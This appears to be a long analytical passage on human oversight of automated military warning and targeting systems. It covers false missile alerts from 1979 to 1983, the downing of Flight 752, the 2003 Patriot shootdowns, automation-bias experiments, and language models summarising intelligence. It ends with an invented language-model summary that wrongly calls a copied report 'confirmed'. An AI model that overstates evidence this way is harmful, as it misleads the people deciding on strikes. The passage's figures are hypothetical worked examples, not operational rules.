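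Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilians nor a civilian object. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. When a good independent sensor can report in 60 seconds and the ship has 180, a captain would struggle to argue that verification wasn't feasible.

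If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires an attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An airliner clearly falls into this category, but it is less clear that an unidentified radar contact does, since its normal purpose is unknown. For combat at sea or in the air that does not put civilians on land at risk, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", a standard slightly less demanding than feasible precautions, according to the ICRC's commentary.

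Neither article gives a probability, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Read literally, the articles require only some doubt, which would rule out nearly every attack because some doubt almost always remains. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only where "substantial doubt" persists after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked in the Galić case (2003) whether someone in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could reasonably have believed the target was military.

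The United States has not ratified the protocol, and its Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. A July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision is closer to the treaty but, like the treaty, does not specify how strong that information must be.

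In the example, a second hostile report raises the chance of an attack to about 90%. Under the formula, the ship should then fire, which Britain's reading might allow but a literal reading would not. About one in ten aircraft shot down on such evidence would be harmless. The formula also combines two questions that the law treats separately. An attacker must first have adequate grounds to believe the target is military, and only then may weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians against the military advantage. Great danger to the ship can't replace those grounds. The rules are stricter in peacetime, since Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

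### False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

American missile warning in the late 1970s resembled a sequential test in which each stage brought in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated several of its failures for the Senate and described the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars later tracked the missile. These sensors relied on different physical effects, so one natural cause was unlikely to produce false readings in both.

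Duty officers met first in a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, nearly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences that followed, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

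On 9 November 1979, displays at four command centres showed a massive Soviet strike. Someone had inadvertently let simulated data into NORAD's live computer system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that a local fault seemed unlikely because the warning appeared at all four centres. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. But the four displays shared one source, so their agreement was no better evidence than a single display. Satellites provided an independent check. After six minutes their data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and leaders decided against retaliation.

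It is unclear how close the November 1979 alarm came to reaching the president. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises a news report from the time, in which defence officials said that staff had treated the alert sceptically and not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes a call that day waking the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who then prepared to call President Carter. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980. A 3 a.m. call fits June better, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

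Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Defense Secretary to President Carter, gives the timing. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

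The officers had three reasons to disbelieve the attack warning. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the figures differed between command posts. Data from the satellites and one type of radar reached all four posts directly, without passing through NORAD's computers. If those sensors would detect 99% of large attacks, and show nothing 99.9% of the time when there is no attack, an empty sensor display divides the odds of an attack by about 100.

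A faulty chip had caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own displays received their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see the errors their system was sending out. On 6 June, the fault recurred while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

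GAO counts this second alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference, but two documents from the time support Hart and Goldwater's count of four. The U.S. Department of Defense memo mentions only a missile display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the incident did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

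SAC's early order to start bomber engines was consistent with the threshold. Suppose that a needless engine start does a thousandth of the harm of an unanswered attack, and that an early start would prevent half of the harm from an attack by saving the bombers. Any chance of an attack above 0.2% then justifies the order. Launching nuclear missiles has an enormous *F* and doesn't stop the ones already on their way, so the same evidence was nowhere near enough to justify a launch. Hart and Goldwater also defended the engine starts, because an attack would have required many further steps, all under senior leaders' control.

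The conference procedure worked less well. On 3 June a Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it also started other preparations automatically. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. Each step was reversible, but the procedure triggered the next one without anyone reconsidering the evidence. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

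Before the failures, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterward, SAC required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. This check removes many false alarms but takes some seconds, and submarine-launched missiles leave few to spare. The Defense Secretary also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real attack warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a genuine attack that arrived just after a burst of stray data. The four conferences they listed don't show whether the controllers could have, since none involved an attack.

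In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missile launches. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits "only a doubting overnight officer", Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, with stopping a retaliatory launch. Petrov could not order a launch. His job was to assess the warning for his superiors, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had judged it real. But he told them it was a false alarm at a time when, according to a declassified American review, Soviet leaders believed that Washington might be preparing a first strike.

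Petrov later told interviewers that the satellites had reported only five missiles, whereas he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The small number was useful evidence immediately, but the lack of radar confirmation was not, because missiles from America would take several minutes to rise above the radar's horizon. A sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence against one only once the sensor should have been able to detect it. By his own account, Petrov decided before he could be sure and thought a good outcome was about as likely as a bad one.

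### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's main airport for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. The most detailed outside account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Its investigators used classified intelligence, but only Iran had full access to the witnesses and the crash site. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was also seeking reparations from Iran. Much of the account's sequence of events comes from Iran's own final report, which the Canadian investigators found evasive, though they had no evidence against its timings.

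Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq four hours earlier and expected an American counterstrike. It had placed mobile missile units around the capital, including a Russian-made Tor-M1 close to the airport's flight paths, and had left the airspace open. According to the final report, the Tor's direction indicator was off by 105 degrees. Binnie (2020), a journalist at Janes, notes that Iran's first account gave 107. The error made an airliner climbing out from the airport to the south-east appear to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

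| Local time | Event, according to Iran |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target and classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it to the coordination centre, but the message doesn't arrive |
| 06:14:39 | With no reply, he fires |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |

The operator's rules required him to get the centre's approval before firing, and Iran says it never delegated this authority to individual operators. The Canadians could not confirm that he tried to call, but they knew of nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission. If the call did fail, he went ahead as if the lack of a reply were consent. The silence was not evidence of what the aircraft was, because a broken link is equally likely whether the target is an airliner or a cruise missile (a likelihood ratio of 1).

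The operator did have a reason to hurry. A missile flying at 250 metres per second crosses the Tor's 12 to 16 km range in 48 to 64 seconds, so waiting another 20 seconds would have used roughly a third of that time. Iran's aerospace commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and that the network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, but Iran's own timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch. The misalignment changed only the target's apparent direction. Experts the Canadians consulted said that it should not have affected the displayed speed or climb, although nobody outside Iran knows how precisely that unit showed altitude.

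The better chances to look again came earlier. Nine airliners left the same airport that morning before Flight 752. Iran says the error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and four of the nine took off after that. Each should have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing one of them with the civil radar picture would have exposed the error. Because of the state of alert, the Canadians doubted Iran's claim that the unit was on standby until five minutes before the flight. They concluded that the operator's commanders had very likely missed many opportunities to find the error.

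An IFF query may not have helped. Russian IFF systems can use a different radio band from civil transponders, and Canada could not establish whether this unit had a working IFF system. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was military approval before take-off, which the flight received. That approval could protect the aircraft only if someone told the missile crew about it, and Canada found no evidence of whether anyone did.

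Closing the airspace would also have been reversible, though the operator could not have done it. It would have delayed some flights, but it would also have made an unidentified target near Tehran far more likely to be a real threat. With the airspace open, and 21 arrivals and nine departures already that morning, a new contact near the airport was most likely another airliner.

### Does faster software leave more time to think?

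Supporters of decision-support systems expect people to use the time that faster software saves for judgment, while critics expect them to use it to act faster. In the ship example, the expected loss falls from 0.33 to 0.18 if the captain uses a saved minute for an independent look, but rises to 2.03 if the captain fires a minute earlier on the first flag.

Whether faster software gives officers more time to check a warning depends partly on who sets the deadline. An incoming missile's arrival time is fixed, so officers can use any second the software saves for checking. In 1980, computers produced an error, but they also showed the same officers both processed warnings and direct sensor data within moments, which helped them recognise the error in minutes. An opponent with faster weapons can remove the extra time, but officers would then need the fast software just to keep the time they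 had.

In planned targeting, commanders set much of the timetable. Suppose a team has 600 minutes a day and spends 40 minutes finding each target and 20 checking it, which gives ten targets. Software then cuts the finding time to ten minutes per target. If the team still produces ten targets, it can spend 50 minutes checking each one. If it produces 20, each gets the same 20-minute check as before, and if the error rate stays the same, the number of wrongly chosen targets doubles. If commanders demand 40, only five minutes are left for each check. Planners worked to a compressed schedule before the strike at Minab, for example, and faster software does not lengthen such a schedule unless somebody decides to lengthen it.

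When Patriot crews switch on automatic engagement, they can no longer use the saved seconds for a human check of each target. There may be no alternative against a salvo of missiles, but there nearly always is one when the target is a building, because a shot fired tomorrow is about as likely to hit it as one fired today. Waiting for the second sensor then carries almost no penalty in the formula, so the case for looking again is strongest in the kind of work where commanders are also most free to speed up.

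When software speeds up target analysis, commanders may use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Published figures on speed don't show which they do. Finding out would require comparing how long each decision took, and what independent checks it received, before and after the software was introduced.

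## Dividing the decision between operator and machine

Time saved for checking is useful only if the person checking can still change the outcome. That depends on whether the machine only advises, acts unless somebody stops it, or acts alone. The division of work also determines what happens when the operator and the machine disagree, which is the only time that using both can improve on using one.

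### If the operator does nothing

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Patriot and Aegis, which are nearly the same. In manual identification, an operator decides whether a track is friendly from its position, speed, radio emissions and IFF replies. In automatic identification, the software assigns that label. In semi-automatic engagement, the software also picks out the threats, but an operator must order each shot. In automatic engagement, the software fires at any track that meets set criteria, and an operator can stop it.

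The last two modes differ in what happens when the operator runs out of time. Suppose the ship's software flags 300 aircraft, of which 100 are attackers. An operator with a good second sensor has time to examine 60% of the flagged aircraft and judges 95% of those correctly. If the software only advises, the ship fires at 6 harmless aircraft and fails to fire at 43 attackers, 40 of which the operator did not examine in time. If the software fires unless vetoed, the ship fires at 86 harmless aircraft and fails to fire at 3 attackers. If the software acts alone, the ship fires at all 200 harmless aircraft.

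The table shows the total loss for each arrangement, assuming that every shot hits and, as before, that shooting down a harmless aircraft is three times as bad as suffering an attack.

| Attackers among 300 flagged aircraft | Machine advises | Machine acts unless vetoed | Machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 261 | 600 |
| 285 | 124 | 28 | 45 |
| 297 | 128 | 13 | 9 |

When most flags are false, the machine should only advise. When 95% of flags are right, the machine should act unless the operator vetoes it. At 99%, the operator's mistaken vetoes do more harm than the correct ones prevent, so the machine does best alone. The same weapon may therefore need a different mode on a quiet day than during a missile attack, and somebody has to notice when conditions change.

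Some tasks are suited to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. But catapult launches vary far less than wartime radar contacts, and no enemy is trying to deceive the computer during a launch.

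### Judging before or after seeing the advice

If the machine advises, the operator can form an opinion before or after seeing its label. Suppose an operator working alone calls 80% of attackers and 20% of harmless aircraft hostile. A hostile call then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the operator and the software make their errors independently, a hostile call that agrees with the software's flag raises the chance of an attack from 33% to 67%.

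Now suppose the operator sees the flag first and goes along with it in half of the cases they would otherwise have called harmless. The operator then calls 90% of attackers and 60% of harmless aircraft hostile. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the operator's agreement raises the chance of an attack to only 43%. A captain who hears "the operator agrees" needs to know whether the operator saw the flag first, because if so, the agreement adds little to the flag.

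### The arithmetic of advice

If the operator judges first, the benefit of the advice depends on how often the operator then changes the answer:

gain = P(advice right, operator wrong) × (rate of switching in those cases) − P(advice wrong, operator right) × (rate of switching in those cases).

Suppose the only possible answers are "hostile" and "not hostile", the machine is right 90% of the time, the operator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent:

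| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72% | 18% |
| Machine wrong | 8% | 2% |

If the operator switches to the machine's answer in half of the cases where the advice would correct a mistake, and in a tenth of the cases where it would cause one, accuracy rises by 0.18 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.1, or 8.2 percentage points. Together they are right 88.2% of the time, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the machine alone.

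The operator and machine together are 1.8 points less accurate than the machine alone because the operator correctly rejects wrong advice in 7.2% of all cases but rejects right advice in 9%. To match the machine, the operator would have to accept 60% of its useful corrections instead of 50%. An operator who could always tell good advice from bad would raise the pair's accuracy to 98%.

An operator who can't tell the machine's correct answers from its mistakes, and so switches to its answer equally often in both cases, can't be more accurate than the machine. Switching half the time gives 85% accuracy, and switching every time gives 90%. Telling this operator to trust the machine more would improve average accuracy, but it would also remove the last protection against the machine's mistakes.

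Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. A captain who thinks mistakenly shooting down an airliner is worse than missing an attacker should calculate the gain separately for hostile and harmless aircraft.

### Shared errors and new situations

The same cases are often hard for both operator and machine, as when fog hides an aircraft's shape. Suppose the machine's accuracy stays at 90% and the operator's at 80%, but both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%. The machine is then right when the operator is wrong in 12% of cases, and the operator is right when the machine is wrong in only 2%. With the same switching rates, the pair is right 85.8% of the time, and even an operator who always knew when to take the machine's advice could raise that only to 92%. The operator adds most when they have information the machine lacks, such as a radio call from the pilot or a notice that an airliner departed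 late.

The case for keeping an operator is stronger in conditions that the machine's designers never tested. Suppose the machine's accuracy drops to 50% in those conditions, while the operator's stays at 80%. With the same switching rates, the pair is right 81% of the time, 31 points better than the machine alone. In familiar conditions, the pair did 1.8 points worse than the machine alone. Keeping the operator therefore improves average accuracy if more than about 5.5% of cases arise in untested conditions.

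This calculation assumes that the operator stays sceptical. If the operator has learned from months of good advice to switch half the time, whether the advice is right or wrong, the pair's accuracy in the new conditions drops to 65%. That is better than the machine's 50%, but worse than the operator would have done alone.

### Two ways to misuse advice

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, causes errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it should have been followed. The switching rates in the formula cover commission and aversion but not omission, because when the machine flags nothing, there is no advice to accept or reject.

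The best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simulated flight to compare people who had only the instruments with people who also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The group without the computer did better, even though the computer was very reliable. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers tested 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. Students in a basic simulator don't represent a trained crew well, but later studies found the same two kinds of error in other groups.

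An aid can make operators worse at noticing dangerous events and still increase the share that is caught. Suppose an operator working alone notices 90% of these events. An aid reports 95% of them, and the operator, who now relies on it, notices only half of the rest. Together they catch 97.5%. But an enemy who learns what kinds of attack the aid misses can use only those, and the operator will then catch half of them, compared with 90% when working alone.

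In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews, a common remedy, were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation hadn't reported and to follow instructions that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong instructions) but not errors of omission (missing unreported events). This may be because a trained person can question wrong advice but has no prompt to check when the machine reports nothing.

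### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice affected the answers of 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They could keep or change their first answer.

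The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. In their statistical model, the chance of people changing their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The estimates at the high end are based on few people, since about three quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index that reached 0.86.

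Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, so many of them had good reason to want advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, they looked only at advice from an algorithm in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the recommendation.

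| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted, with right or wrong advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates of following wrong advice in the second and last rows differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% in the second row are shares of all trials. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so in roughly half of those trials the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row comes from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The regression is the more useful measure of how often people follow wrong advice. In both calculations, the cadets did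 so about half as often as the civilians.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. According to the paper, they cover trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But half of the civilians' 7,020 trials were easier ones, and the civilians received an algorithm's advice in 45% of trials. That gives about 1,580 easier trials with an algorithm's advice, almost exactly the number counted. The 718 and 229 "rejections" therefore probably include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

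A rough correction assumes that half of the cadets' 516 trials contained correct advice and that their first answers were as accurate as in practice (77%). They would then have already agreed with the advice in about 199 of those 258 trials, so only about 30 of the 229 apparent rejections would be real, or 6% of all trials. For civilians, who were right 52% of the time in practice, the same estimate gives about 19%. The true figures are probably higher, since the time limit and partly hidden features made these rounds harder than practice. Still, the published counts don't establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to correct advice, or that aversion was several times as common as automation bias.

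The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because participants saw every aircraft and had to classify it. In a real air picture, an operator may never look at a track that the software has marked harmless. The advice was unrealistic too, since it was wrong about half the time even when the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described that way (8.5% against 4.6%), although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

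Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. The study's design can't confirm this, because the cadets had chosen a military career, were much better at the task, and took the survey three years later than the civilians. The cadets also weren't tired, under attack or responsible for a weapon during the survey.

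### What the pooled experiments show

The advice formula predicts that a pair will often beat the person and lose to the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To pool different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the typical spread between participants. Combinations scored 0.64 of that spread above people alone, but 0.23 below the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

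The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the machine was better alone. The combination fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better, and beat both by 0.46 when the person was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the advice. An operator therefore needs to stay skilled at identifying aircraft without the machine, which is difficult if the machine does it every day.

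Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI programs searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the earlier analysis is still informative because the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies.

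The two analyses differ on explanations. In the earlier one, neither explaining the advice nor showing the machine's confidence made a significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. That comparison was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. For a crew with seconds to decide, the evidence doesn't justify relying on explanations as the main safeguard.

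The results undermine the assumption that a person and a machine together are automatically safer than the better of the two alone. But neither analysis shows that a force should remove the operator whenever the machine scores higher, because most of the experiments didn't involve an enemy, and average scores are weak evidence about the rare cases in which a person might prevent a disaster.

### Time pressure and anchoring

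People can also be swayed by advice without adopting it. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 30%, sees the machine's estimate of 90%, and settles on 60%. Researchers measure this influence, called anchoring, as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Here the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. Equal weighting is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good. If the machine's typical error is half the officer's, the weighting rule from sensor fusion would give the machine a weight of 0.8.

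In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved overall performance, but in about 7% of cases its estimate led an expert to replace a correct first judgment with a wrong one.

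Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger, but it didn't make the reversals more frequent. The experts relied more on the AI's estimate when time was short, although their own earlier estimates still had slightly more influence. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's estimate. The sample was small, and no lives depended on the answers. The earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues review found that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some cases and reduced it in others. An air defence force would need to measure the effect with its own crews and deadlines.

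### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

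The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, so the Patriot crew couldn't use the missing reply as an independent check on the classification.

The Tornado gave no IFF reply for two reasons. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, so it couldn't answer an encrypted query. The battery could have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry thought this might be because the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.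 It also thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the British inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training emphasised generic threats over recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story, reports that after an American investigation, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it also listed the classification criteria, rules, training and communications as contributory factors.

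In April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* recounts another incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

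But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Software that mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile would produce 41 false alarms, and nine correct ones if it caught every missile. At one in 10,000, it would still produce about four false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war. The Army had chosen a mode suited to the bottom row of the earlier table, when conditions were closer to the top row.

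Requiring an operator to approve each shot didn't solve the problem. In some of the incidents, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. If operators approve every recommendation, they add delay without catching any of the machine's errors. The Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics described the training as rote drills that gave crews little practice in judgment.

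It is debatable whether the crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They accepted a wrong label, but they had little information that contradicted it and had followed their training and rules. Kahn and colleagues argue in general terms that when procedures tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who set those procedures. The British findings point more to that kind of fault than to a lapse by the crew.

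The board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. The Navy already preferred human decisions on Aegis, where several trained sailors help identify a track, but the crew of the Vincennes still shot down Iran Air 655. More control helps only if operators have good evidence of their own and can read it correctly. The board noted that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and it also wanted the encrypted IFF mode fixed because that mode had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises.

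### Design choices and the evidence for them

Asking operators to record a judgment before they see the machine's has the best theoretical support, because it preserves an independent opinion and shows where the two disagree. A force can also use the record to calculate every term in the advice formula. There is less direct evidence that the procedure helps. Participants in both aircraft identification studies judged first, and many still followed wrong advice, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. The procedure takes a few seconds, so it suits planned targeting better than a missile attack.

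Experiments give little direct support for displaying the age and source of each report. Showing a single confidence score made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a score doesn't show the operator what to check. The case for showing sources comes mainly from accidents. A Patriot display that listed "no reply to encrypted query, Mode 1 codes not loaded" beside the missile label would have shown the crew that the missing reply was weak evidence for that label. The cadets' response to descriptions of testing suggests that people will use such information if they get it, which is a reason to make sure it is accurate.

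Some designers would also require operators to give a reason before accepting a recommendation. The closest evidence comes from Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who put professional pilots in flight scenarios and held some of them more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Letting operators enter "system says hostile" as the reason would probably change little. Asking for one piece of evidence that the software didn't use would be a better test, because an operator who can't name any learns that their approval adds nothing.

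Limiting the number of decisions per operator has clearer support. The pathologists relied more on the AI when time was short, and participants in the 9,000-person survey switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. In this section's first example, with 100 attackers among the 300 flagged aircraft and the machine only advising, the total loss falls from 61 to about 42 if the operator has time to examine 90% of the flagged aircraft instead of 60%. A force can free up that time by adding operators or by having the software raise fewer false alarms. It can also cap approvals per hour, although commanders would then have to accept fewer strikes when the cap is reached.

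None of these measures would do much about errors of omission, which neither training nor a second crew member reduced in the flight studies. Operators could examine a random sample of the tracks that the software did not flag. If 0.3% of unflagged aircraft are hostile, as with the ship's classifier, a sample of 100 would contain an attacker only about a quarter of the time, so sampling can't protect the ship during an attack. But over thousands of contacts, it would show whether that rate was rising, and it would give operators regular practice at identifying aircraft without a label.

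## Using language models to read and summarise reports

Military staff learn much of what they know about a place from text, such as observers' reports, intercepted conversations, news articles and social media posts. A large language model can search and summarise this material. It is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System.

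### From a question to a summary

Suppose an analyst asks about the current use of a building. Search software has already cut the stored reports into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and retrieves the passages that match it best, perhaps ten out of thousands. The language model then uses the question and those passages to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In some systems the model works as an agent, writing its own search queries and choosing which results to open. Either way, a report that the search leaves out can't affect the answer.

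Sensor fusion software weights each position by the sensor's stated error, but a language model has no error figure for a report unless someone supplies one. A report's influence on the summary depends on all the text the model receives, including features unrelated to whether the report is true, such as its place in the list. Staff can avoid some of this by having the model extract only who observed what and when, then having an analyst or an ordinary program weigh the reports.

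### Three reports on one building

In this invented case, the file on Building 14 contains three reports:

| Date of report | Stated use | Where the statement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Arms depot | An observer saw soldiers unloading ammunition |
| June 2019 | Clinic | A satellite image showed ambulances and a new public entrance |
| January 2026 | Arms depot | Staff copied the 2016 text into a new database |

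A model might summarise them like this:

> Building 14 is an arms depot, according to a 2016 report confirmed in January 2026. One report from 2019 suggested possible medical use.

The dates are accurate, but the word "confirmed" turns a copy into a second observation. A better summary would be:

> The file does not establish what Building 14 is used for now. An observer saw ammunition there in March 2016, but a satellite image showed a clinic in June 2019. The January 2026 report only repeats the 2016 text, and the file contains no observation of the building after June 2019.

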